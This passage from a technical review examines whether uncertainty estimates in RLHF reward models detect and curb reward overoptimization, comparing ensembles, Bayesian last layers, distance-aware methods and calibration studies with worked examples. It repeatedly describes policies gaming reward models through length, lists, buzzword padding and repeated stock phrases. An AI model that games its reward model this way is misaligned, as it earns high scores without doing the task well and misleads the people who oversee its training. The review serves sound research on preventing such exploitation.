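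On six of the seven sets, Jev's confidence tended to be lower on its wrong answers. But its overlap with the other judges was greatest among its most confident answers. An uncertainty estimate based on either Jev's confidence or the disagreement between judges would have missed most of these errors.

Some of these confident mistakes may not be errors. In 72 cases several people had graded the text, and in 62 of those they disagreed with each other. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human graders knew. The study shows that errors overlap across architectures, but not how much worse the overlap becomes under optimization, because nobody had optimized the texts against these judges.

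### A formula that assumes the wrong shape

The second mechanism can occur in a single reward model, such as one with a Bayesian last layer, whose uncertainty is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Here H measures how much the training comparisons varied along each of the features z. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. The predicted reward uses estimated weights, so if w is the list of errors in those weights, the error of the score is e = w · z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

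|e| ≤ √(wᵀHw) · √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The first factor measures how wrong the weights are and is the same for every output, and the second is u. So u bounds the error up to a constant, as long as the true reward is a weighted sum of these features.

Suppose there are two features and H = diag(10000, 10). The first could be length, which varied in thousands of comparisons, and the second something rare, such as a table. An output with ten units of the first feature and none of the second has u = √(100/10000) = 0.1. An output with only one unit of the second has u = √(1/10) ≈ 0.32. The very long answer therefore has less than a third of the uncertainty of the answer with a table.

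That is right if the reward keeps rising with length at the same rate. Suppose instead that the reward rises by 0.5 per unit up to two units and then levels off, and that all the labelled answers were between zero and two units long. The model correctly learns a slope of 0.5 from them, so it predicts a reward of 5 for the ten-unit answer, while the true reward is 1. The error is 4 but u is only 0.1, so cancelling the error would require λ = 40. That λ would also take 12.6 points off the answer with a table, even if its score was correct.

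The formula does give higher uncertainty outside the labelled range. Along this feature, u is at most 0.02 within that range and 0.1 at ten units, which is at least five times as high. But this increase is small next to the uncertainty from a rare feature. More data of the same kind makes u a worse guide to the error. With a hundred times as many comparisons between answers of up to two units, u at ten units falls to 0.01 while the error stays at 4. Labelling longer answers would reveal the error, but a straight line still couldn't fit both the rise and the plateau.

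In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this bound for reward models, assuming an infinitely wide network. Their bound has the form |e| ≤ b · u + constant, where the constant limits how far the true reward can depart from a weighted sum of the features. They drop the constant when comparing outputs because it is the same for all of them. But the departure it limits can vary between outputs. In the length example, the departure is zero at two units and accounts for the entire error at ten.

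In their experiments, the formula still did fairly well. A 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human, and a policy was trained to maximize the reward from a 7-billion-parameter model. As training went on, the gap between the two models' rewards grew, and so did u. The disagreement among three smaller reward models followed the gap less closely than u did. But part of the match between u and the gap may come from both rising over time, and not from an ability to tell which of the policy's current outputs are overrated.

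They then trained policies on real human preferences, subtracting u from the reward of each output. Against a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalized policy won 50% of comparisons and lost 30% on Reddit summaries, and won 33.5% and lost 27% on assistant dialogues. The formula can evidently be useful even when the model form is wrong, but it doesn't detect the errors that the wrong form causes.

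### Would a more flexible model solve it?

The same problem affects ensembles. A model's expected squared error has three parts: noise in the labels, variance (how much the prediction would change with another seed or another sample of data) and the square of the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging predictions over all seeds and samples. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty capture at most the variance. Many capture only part of it. If the members of an ensemble differ in their seeds but learn from the same comparisons, a quirk of those comparisons affects all of them, so their disagreement doesn't reflect it. Training each member on a different resample of the data helps capture the variance due to sampling, but not the bias.

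They illustrate this with an ensemble of neural networks trained to learn a curve from noisy points. On the left, the curve oscillated quickly and there was almost no noise. Regularization, which training uses to prevent overfitting, kept the networks' predictions too smooth to follow the oscillations. All the networks erred in much the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty there stayed low. They instead modeled the misfit as noise, and greatly overestimated how noisy the points were.

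This suggests looking at the predicted noise as well, since misfit can show up there, but only where outputs have been labelled. Nobody has labelled the ten-unit answer, so its misfit appears in neither estimate.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes the same point about linear models applied to nonlinear problems, but says that the inconsistency disappears if the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues accept that flexible networks could represent the true function, but argue that training on limited data with regularization still leaves a bias. Flexibility is also of limited help for exploited outputs. A flexible model can fit the plateau once it has labels there, but without them many continuations fit the data equally well, and which one each network learns depends on tendencies that all the networks may share.

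### What distance can and can't detect

If the risky outputs lie far from the training data, u could measure that distance directly. An estimate is distance-aware if it increases with the distance between an output and the training examples. Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argued that good uncertainty estimates need this property. They reasoned that the data don't constrain what happens far away from them, so the best way to guard against the worst case is to use the model's prediction near the data and a maximally uncertain one elsewhere.

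In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) change a network in two ways. They replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions return to a default value, with high uncertainty, away from the data. They also limit how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, which helps keep different inputs apart. Without this limit, a network may map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse, and the output layer can't recover the distance between them.

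This approach would fix the length example. Suppose the Gaussian process has a default standard deviation of 2 and treats answers as related only if they are within a unit or two of each other. The ten-unit answer is eight units from the nearest label, so u is 2.0 no matter how many short answers have labels, and λ = 2 cancels the error of 4. The predicted reward would also return to its default instead of rising to 5, so there would be much less to exploit.

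Real exploits do often look unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to keep only the features relevant to preferences. In the space of those features, responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking were much further from the starting policy's typical responses than the trained policy's other responses were. The paper measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the typical spread in each direction and is closely related to the last-layer formula. But GPT-4 would not have flagged responses that fooled both it and the reward model, and these may be the most ordinary-looking.

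These estimates also depend on the choice of reference data. For example, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor for their novelty penalty on responses from the starting policy, as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore measures how unusual a response is for that policy, much as a KL penalty does, rather than how few labels exist for similar responses. It also uses features from the reward model's own early layers, so it can't detect differences that those layers discard.

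Measures of distance from the training data can't detect errors on outputs that resemble that data. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will overrate confident wrong answers, and the training data will contain plenty of them. Distance also fails to reveal errors if the features don't encode whether a claim is true, because a false answer can then have nearly the same features as a true one. Conversely, a good but original answer will have a high u, so avoiding outputs with high u also means passing up some good answers.

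The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found probably include both kinds. Summaries twice as long as before are far from most of the labelled ones, so a distance-aware estimate might flag them. Lists made up 8% of the labelled responses, so a single list isn't unusual. But half of the policy's answers were lists, and an estimate that scores one output at a time can't detect that increase.

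## Does uncertainty still rank errors correctly after optimization?

Whether a penalty protects against overoptimization depends on how u ranks the optimized policy's outputs, and few published studies seem to have measured this directly. On ordinary outputs, language reward models can be well calibrated and still rank their errors poorly. The closest to a direct test used simulated robots. After optimization, the ranking was worse for one robot and about as good as before for another. In language models, u tends to rise while a policy overoptimizes, but this doesn't establish that u is higher on the overrated outputs than on the policy's other outputs at the same stage.

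### Good calibration and weak ranking on ordinary summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons between summaries. The members of an ensemble all started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialized output layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The ensemble's preference predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

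They then used uncertainty to choose 4,096 comparisons to label, taking those on which the members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was no better than one trained on comparisons chosen at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports another negative result from 2026, in which a policy was trained on model-written preference data chosen by disagreement. Such failures could mean that disagreement is a poor guide to error, or that all the comparisons are about equally informative.

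Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probabilities to measure error, but human labels don't reveal them. They therefore trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human data and used it in place of the annotators. If the oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, they labelled it as preferred with 70% probability. They then trained new ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, labelled in this way. The error on a comparison was the KL divergence between the ensemble's preference probability and the oracle's, and u was the variance of the members' probabilities.

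The Spearman correlation between u and this error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. If the two quantities follow a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with the higher u has the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of ensemble members might be enough, which seems optimistic. Extra members make the estimate of disagreement more precise, but 42 normally distributed scores already give a variance estimate with a relative error of about 22%. Most of the remaining problem is probably error that the members share, which Gleave and Irving themselves attribute to the common pretrained model.

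The oracle design measures error by comparing probabilities, as the calibration error does, so it is barely affected by mistakes at large score gaps. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 5 and a predicted gap of 10, the KL divergence is at most 0.03. If the oracle gives each side of a pair 50% and the ensemble gives one side 70%, the divergence is at least 0.08, although the gap is off by only 0.85. Optimization pushes a policy toward very high scores, where this measure is least sensitive. The study also covers only summarization, and no policy had been optimized against these reward models, so the 0.36 figure applies to ordinary outputs.

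### Four kinds of estimator on a fixed benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, offers a broader and more recent comparison. It covers four kinds of estimator:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one shared language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the language model
- dropout with 20 random masks
- a Bayesian last layer

The researchers trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models.

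For the two base models examined in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, though the small-network ensemble's bound error rose sharply with a 32-billion-parameter base model.

The ranking scores differed more. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small-network ensemble on one of the training datasets. Both methods use the features of a fixed language model, and both improved a good deal when that model had already been trained to score responses. The gains shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

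A prediction is confident if the intervals r̂ ± βu of the two responses don't overlap. When a confident prediction is wrong, the lower bound of the worse response is above the upper bound of the better one. The worse response therefore still scores higher after a penalty with λ = β, so confident wrong predictions are the ones a developer should worry about.

The score doesn't always treat them that way. With T right predictions and F wrong ones, of which T_c and F_c are confident, the version used in the experiments is

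score = T_c/(T + 0.2F) − F_c/(F + 0.2T).

The 0.2 makes the score depend partly on accuracy. In the simplest form it is 0. The paper's appendix gives two sets of counts, which the simplest form can't tell apart:

| Confident among 100 right predictions | Confident among 10 wrong predictions | Simplest form | With the 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

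The second method is confident in half of its mistakes and the first in only a fifth, yet the version with the 0.2 clearly favours the second. That may suit someone who wants many confident labels, but it is wrong for someone who wants to stop a policy from exploiting mistakes.

Even a constant u can get a good ranking score. If u is the same everywhere, a prediction counts as confident whenever the gap in r̂ is large enough. Suppose the gap is that large for 80% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones. The simplest form of the score is then 0.5, even though subtracting λu does not change any choice.

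*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out optimization, on the grounds that the result of a training run depends on many other things, which would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This is fair for penalized runs, where λ, the KL weight and the learning rate all affect the outcome. But testing the ranking after optimization doesn't require a penalized run. One can optimize a policy on r̂ alone, collect its outputs and compare u with the errors.

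### Replaying the policies that exploited a model

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on simulated robots. An ensemble of networks learns from recorded data to predict a robot's next state and reward. The policy then trains only inside this learned model, so it can earn high predicted returns by going where the predictions are wrong.

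The researchers first trained policies with no penalty. They compared each policy's predicted return in the learned model with its actual return in the real simulator, and kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most. They then ran these policies inside the learned model to generate trajectories and recorded six penalties at every step. To measure the model's error, they loaded each state and action into the real simulator and calculated the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states.

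For comparison, they also measured the error on "transfer" data, collected in the same environment by policies other than the one that produced the training data. The table gives the Spearman correlations between penalty and error for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the one-legged Hopper.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting policies |
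| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

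Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the standard deviation correctly ranks two HalfCheetah steps by error 81% of the time on transfer data and 72% on the exploiting policies. For Hopper, it does so about 80% of the time on both. The same four penalties did well on both tests, but the transfer test did not show that they would do worse on the exploiting policies in HalfCheetah.

A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean the estimator got worse, because correlation also depends on how much the errors vary. Suppose u is the error plus unrelated noise with standard deviation 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.89 when the errors have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.45 when their standard deviation is 0.5. The exploiting policies may have visited states with a different spread of errors. The averages also include one HalfCheetah dataset on which the researchers believe the policies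 never exploited the model.

Along a single trajectory, errors came in spikes, from which the predictions often recovered. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a penalty can flag the worst steps. For the worst 1%, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are spikes, so averaged over thresholds, there were roughly three false alarms for every spike correctly flagged. Flagging at random would have given an average precision of about 0.01, so the ensemble standard deviation is still useful. But rare errors are hard to isolate even with a high AUROC, and every false alarm adds unnecessary caution.

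The penalties flagged large errors better than they flagged states far from the recorded data. The standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the 10% of steps with the largest errors and 0.79 for detecting the 10% farthest from the data. The learned model sometimes stayed accurate far from the data, and the penalty could then be low, as it should be.

Rank correlation also didn't determine which penalty worked best. When the researchers tuned their method separately for each dataset, the ensemble variance never performed well in Hopper but brought large gains in HalfCheetah. Yet the variance and the standard deviation have nearly the same rank correlations in both environments. They differ in how steeply the penalty grows, which the Spearman correlation doesn't measure.

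### Dynamics error and reward error

This test measures errors in predicting the robot's next state, and the correlations may not carry over to rewards. If the learned model misplaces a leg by ten centimetres, the squared error is the same whether the mistake makes the robot seem faster or slower, but a policy would exploit only the mistake that makes it seem faster. A small dynamics error can also grow, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. A reward model usually scores a finished text once, and the errors that matter are scores that are too high.

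The robot experiments also had two advantages over language models. The simulator gave the true next state for almost any state and action, whereas the true reward of a text has to come from people or another imperfect model. And the networks in the ensemble didn't start from one pretrained model, the shared origin that Gleave and Irving blame for the weak correlations they found. Language reward models may well do worse than 0.61.

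These policies were trained without a penalty on u. Training a policy to maximize r̂ − λu would favor errors with low u, so the correlation on its outputs could be lower still.

### Language models during optimization

In the experiment described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of a language reward model during optimization. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe overoptimization and randomly mislabelled 30% of the training comparisons. Every 10 steps of a 1,500-step run, they recorded the policy's outputs with r̂, the gold reward and u. They could therefore measure true reward error on the outputs of a policy under optimization, which neither Gleave and Irving nor Lu and colleagues did.

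The last-layer u followed the gap between predicted and gold reward more closely than disagreement among three smaller reward models did. On Reddit summaries, that disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three didn't help. These results appear only in plots, with no correlation coefficient to compare with the 0.36 or the 0.61.

The earlier caveat applies here too, since u and the gap may correlate only because both rise during training. Suppose that at three stages of training the average error is 1, 2 and 3 and the average u is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Within each stage, error and u vary independently across outputs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Pooling all the outputs gives a correlation of 0.73, even though u doesn't help identify which outputs are overrated at any stage. A developer could still use such a u to decide when to stop training.

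For training, u has to rank responses correctly within a single stage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's example, one of four responses is padded with buzzwords and gets a score of 20, while a good, brief answer gets 8. The average is 9, so the padded response receives a training signal of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. To correct this, u has to be higher on the padded response than on the good one. An increase in u on all four responses over the previous thousand steps isn't enough. The paper's method gives less weight to responses with wider calibrated intervals. The proof that these intervals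 cover the true reward assumes that the policy's responses are interchangeable with the held-out calibration data, and optimization undermines that assumption.

An appendix to the paper by Zhang and colleagues shows that even the trend in uncertainty during training can be misleading. They also computed u with a Gaussian process on the same last-layer features. On Reddit summaries, this u rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, while the predicted and gold rewards were still close together. Presumably the outputs became less like the reward model's training data before the reward model began to overrate them. A penalty based on this estimate would have slowed the policy down during a harmless part of training.

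### When disagreement is informative

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, report correlations for individual outputs. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, with different random seeds. On responses from the starting policy, the Pearson correlation between the uncertainty and the gold reward was −0.05, so the uncertainty was almost no help in identifying bad responses.

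Bukharin and colleagues then trained a second policy to find responses that the first reward model scores highly and the second scores poorly. On this policy's outputs, the correlation was −0.70. The first model's scores were similar in the two sets of responses, so a low gold reward in the second set largely means that the first model overrated the response. They conclude that high disagreement is informative, while low disagreement is mostly noise. They advise against penalizing disagreement directly, and instead use it to find bad examples for retraining the reward model.

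The contrast is partly due to the experiment's design. The adversarial policy produced a much wider range of uncertainty, which tends to strengthen a correlation. The paper also uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the quantity the adversarial policy maximizes, which is the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. If the plots show the latter, some of the −0.70 correlation reflects the second model giving bad responses low scores. A policy rewarded for disagreement also isn't rewarded for finding responses that both models overrate, which a disagreement penalty would miss.

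The −0.70 describes a kind of response that ordinary optimization of this reward model rarely produced. The researchers counted how often a response scored above average on the first reward model although its gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversarial policy produced such a response on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. A policy trained only to raise the first model's score did so on 1.3%, even after three times as many training steps as gave the best results.

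## Do better-calibrated models lead to better optimized outcomes?

Better calibration sometimes leads to better results, but the link is weak. In several experiments with reward models, an uncertainty penalty improved the policy. None of these experiments varied calibration alone, so they don't show that calibration was the reason. Calibration can be varied alone in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to an unknown function, and there it made little difference until it was very poor.

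### Penalties that helped

The best-known success is a 2023 experiment by Coste and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard, and had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models. The members of each ensemble had the same training data and started from the same pretrained network, differing only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

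With best-of-n, for n up to 12,500, ensembles reached a final gold reward up to 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. These gains overstate the penalty's effect because they apply to all the ensemble rules, including the plain mean, which doesn't use u. They also compare rewards at the largest n, so part of the gain may come from the single models' decline.

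The plain mean is the fairer comparison. None of the ensemble rules overoptimized with clean labels, and only the mean did with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, still needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization entirely, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably, and the mean did best at 0.1 when labels were noisy. Penalizing disagreement therefore seems to have been more selective than keeping the policy close to its starting point.

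Coste and colleagues tracked the ensemble's variance during reinforcement learning, but didn't measure whether u was calibrated or ranked errors correctly. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean and about 20% when it optimized the penalized reward. They take this as a hint that the penalty prevented exploitation. But a policy trained to avoid variance will produce low-variance outputs even if variance is unrelated to error.

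A penalty can also help just by weakening the optimization. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rises to a peak as the distance d from the starting policy grows, then falls back to its starting level when d is twice its value at the peak. From there, a penalty that only reduced d by a quarter would restore the gold reward to 75% of its peak. One can test for this by shuffling the u values among the responses to each prompt and seeing whether the penalty still helps.

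Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, obtained u from a single 70-million-parameter reward model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small sets of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. They used a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell curve. This extends the Bayesian last layer to weights throughout the network, so an output has a high u if its score depends on weights that the training data barely constrain.

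The experiments used best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, with up to 12,500 responses each and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell. Subtracting the standard deviation or the variance helped about equally. An ensemble also did much better than the single unpenalized model, and adding the penalty improved it further. The paper's conclusion mentions a similar gain in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

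Yang and colleagues report no measure of calibration or ranking. The penalty lowers the predicted reward more as n grows, which they take as a sign that u works, but an uninformative u would produce the same pattern. For example, if r̂ and λu are independent and normally distributed across responses, each with standard deviation 1, the penalty lowers the r̂ of the chosen response by 0.45 at n = 10 and by 1.1 at n = 12,500.

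The paper also includes an overoptimized policy's response, which repeats phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The response has a predicted reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. Reporting u for this response would have been a small but direct test of whether the penalty detects exploits.

### A successful penalty with a puzzling u

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested u more thoroughly in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model predicts the mean and standard deviation of each response's reward. They define u as the average overlap between a response's predicted reward distribution and those of other responses, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions.

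They first reversed a growing share of the training labels. u rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again. u was also lower on average for ordinary chat than for five datasets of mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern. However, both tests compare averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether u differs usefully between responses to the same prompt.

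To test the penalty, Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini judged how often its answers beat GPT-4o's.

| Reward used in training | Steps until the best win rate | Best win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble mean − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Ensemble minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
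| Mean − 10 × overlap | 960 | 54.7% |

The variance penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues improved on the ensemble mean by less than a point here. That fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues and of Afrin and Shihab, who found little or no benefit beyond averaging. The overlap penalty did much better, although the table doesn't report variation between runs. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the new reward model performed about as well as an ordinary one, so the gain seems to come from the penalty.

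It is less clear why the penalty works. For two distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the overlap is

exp(−(difference in means)²/(8σ²)).

It therefore shrinks as a response's score moves away from the others. Suppose all other responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with the same mean and standard deviation has u = 1, the maximum. A response with a mean of 4 has u = 0.14 if its standard deviation is also 1, and 0.52 if its standard deviation is 3. At λ = 10, the ordinary response loses 10 points, while the high-scoring one loses 1.4 or 5.2. The high-scoring response's lead grows from 4 points to 12.6 or 8.8.

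In this simple case, the penalty pushes the policy toward unusually high scores, where exploits tend to be. The effect may be smaller in practice, because real scores are more spread out and the researchers compare each response with others from the same training run. Still, subtracting the predicted standard deviation, which avoids this problem, produced a worse policy. Although the experiment is good evidence that a penalty can help, it is poor evidence that the penalty helped by identifying overrated outputs.

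### Does caution ever backfire?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution early in training can make later exploitation worse. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The setting β controls how close the policy stays to its starting point.

The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. Answer accuracy was the true reward. They measured the reward models' disagreement but didn't subtract it from the reward, so the experiment doesn't test an uncertainty penalty.

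The damage measure divides predicted and true reward by their starting values, subtracts the scaled true reward from the scaled predicted reward, and sums the positive differences over training. Total damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. Average disagreement also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the more cautious policies' responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

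Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In addition, β set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the effect of the earlier training can't be separated from that of the later penalty.

The measure itself is a bigger problem. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The formula divides by the starting value plus only about 0.0000001, so a later accuracy of about a third would produce a number of this size. The measure counts negative differences as zero, so this run could look undamaged regardless of how the reward models behaved.

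The proposed explanation is that a higher β makes the policy's outputs less varied. But the measured variety was almost the same for all three policies, and the proof in the appendix shows that variety increases with β. Caution in one stage of training may well fail to protect the next, but this experiment is too small and too hard to interpret to establish this.

### Changing calibration on purpose

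Bayesian optimization allows a cleaner test. A typical task is to find the training settings that give a neural network the lowest error when each trial takes a lot of computation. A surrogate model predicts a mean and standard deviation for the result of each untried setting. A rule uses both to pick the next setting to try, and the surrogate learns from the result. Regret is the gap between the best result found and the best possible one.

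In the first version of their study, from January 2023, Foldager and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments with each of four types of surrogate:

- Gaussian processes
- deep ensembles, which combine several neural networks
- random forests, which combine many decision trees
- Bayesian neural networks, which treat all their weights as uncertain

The experiments covered ten test functions for each number of input variables from one to ten, with ten random starts per function. Each run evaluated 10 random points and then 90 chosen by the optimizer. The calibration errors below are the average of (C(p) − p)², as defined earlier, for surrogates trained on 100 random points and tested on 1,000 others.

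| Surrogate | Calibration error | Final regret | Correlation between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 0.003 | 0.0013 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.0022 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.0316 | −0.04 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.089 | 0.5614 | −0.23 |
| All runs together | | | 0.28 |

Across all runs, worse calibration went with higher regret. Within three of the four model types, there was almost no relationship, and within the fourth, Bayesian neural networks, worse calibration went with lower regret. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

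The overall correlation arises here because the Bayesian neural networks were both badly calibrated and bad at finding the optimum. Their regret was higher than random search's 0.30. If we combine the published averages, standard deviations and within-type correlations, we get an overall correlation of about 0.27 for all four model types, close to the reported 0.28, and about −0.01 without the Bayesian neural networks.

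The type of surrogate affects both calibration and the accuracy of the predicted means. Random forests were almost as well calibrated as Gaussian processes, but their regret was 24 times as high.

Correlations within a type could still miss an effect, so Foldager and colleagues also changed the uncertainty directly. They multiplied every predicted standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the optimization. This changes calibration but not which inputs have the highest uncertainty, much as changing λ does for a penalty. All four types were initially overconfident, so moderately widening their intervals improved calibration. But Gaussian processes and deep ensembles had the lowest regret with the original intervals. At equal calibration error, overconfident surrogates generally did better than underconfident ones.

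Regret rose quickly only once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08, which is roughly the error of a surrogate whose interval widths are close to useless. If a surrogate's predictions are too high as often as they are too low, but its intervals have almost no width, half the outcomes fall below every predicted quantile. C(p) is then 0.5 at every level, and the average of (0.5 − p)² is 1/12, or about 0.083. Infinitely wide intervals give the same error.

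Recalibrating the surrogates during optimization didn't help either. It lowered the calibration error of all four types, for example from 0.039 to 0.014 for random forests. But regret rose from 0.032 to 0.040 for random forests and from 0.0022 to 0.0038 for deep ensembles, and it hardly changed for Gaussian processes.

The published version of the study used 2,560 runs on test functions for each combination of surrogate and selection rule, and another 600 on real tuning problems. On the tuning problems, Foldager and colleagues found that deep ensembles had the lowest regret, 0.0013 compared with 0.0034 for Gaussian processes, although the ensembles' calibration error was more than twice as high. Recalibration improved both calibration and regret for random forests but worsened both for Gaussian processes and deep ensembles. For the smaller of two Bayesian neural networks, it improved calibration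 but nearly doubled regret.

### How much carries over to reward models

Bayesian optimization tolerates errors that would be harmful in a reward model, because every choice brings a new label. Evaluating an overrated input reveals its true value, and the optimizer can then look elsewhere. In the constructed population, a single evaluation would show that an exploit is worth −3 instead of 5, whereas a fixed reward model keeps scoring it 5. A bad choice also wastes only one evaluation in Bayesian optimization, because regret depends on the best input found, while a user who receives an exploited output gets no benefit from the better ones.

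One common rule in Bayesian optimization adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted value so that the optimizer explores unfamiliar inputs, whereas an uncertainty penalty subtracts it. If the standard deviation is too small, a Bayesian optimizer may miss a promising region, while a penalized policy may exploit an error. So the finding that overconfidence does less harm than underconfidence may not hold for penalties.

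The within-type correlations matter more for reward models. They show that lower average calibration error does not necessarily accompany better results, even when the optimizer keeps receiving new labels. There is less reason to expect better results when the reward model is fixed.

### Where recalibration did help

The strongest evidence that calibration helps comes from Malik and colleagues, who recalibrated the predictive models of several decision-making systems in 2019. One system repeatedly chose an action and then learned its reward. It used a linear model to predict the reward of each action and picked the action with the highest predicted mean plus α standard deviations.

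On two simulated datasets that fitted the linear model, recalibration made no difference. On four real datasets that probably didn't fit it, recalibration raised the total reward, for example from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest-cover data, where the best possible total was 1,200 in each case. So recalibration can partly make up for a wrong model form.

Careful tuning might have achieved the same result. If all actions share one recalibration function, choosing the action with the highest recalibrated quantile has the same effect as changing α. Foldager and colleagues likewise suggest that, if the only goal is a better search, tuning the amount of exploration might work better than recalibrating.

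Another system ordered perishable goods for a supermarket. Recalibrating its demand forecasts reduced the sum of waste and unmet demand for 100 products from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or 18%. The store threw away more (2.2% of the goods shipped, up from 1.0%) but ran out less often. Calibration helps directly here because the planner has to weigh the probability of ordering too much against that of ordering too little. The store's orders also don't change what customers want, so forecasts calibrated on past sales remain relevant for the optimized policy, whereas optimizing against a reward model changes the outputs the model has to score.

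Recalibration also helped with simulated robots. On one task, the system needed half as many samples as the previous best method. The system collected new data with the current policy and recalibrated after every trial, so its calibration data stayed up to date as the policy changed. Recalibration also made the predictions more accurate in one of the robot tasks, so the benefit may not come from better uncertainty estimates alone.

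Malik and colleagues proved that a model correctly predicts a policy's average reward if it is calibrated on the situations and actions that policy produces. Calibration on the outputs of π0 doesn't meet this condition for the optimized policy π. They also acknowledge that a badly calibrated model may work well if it ranks actions correctly.

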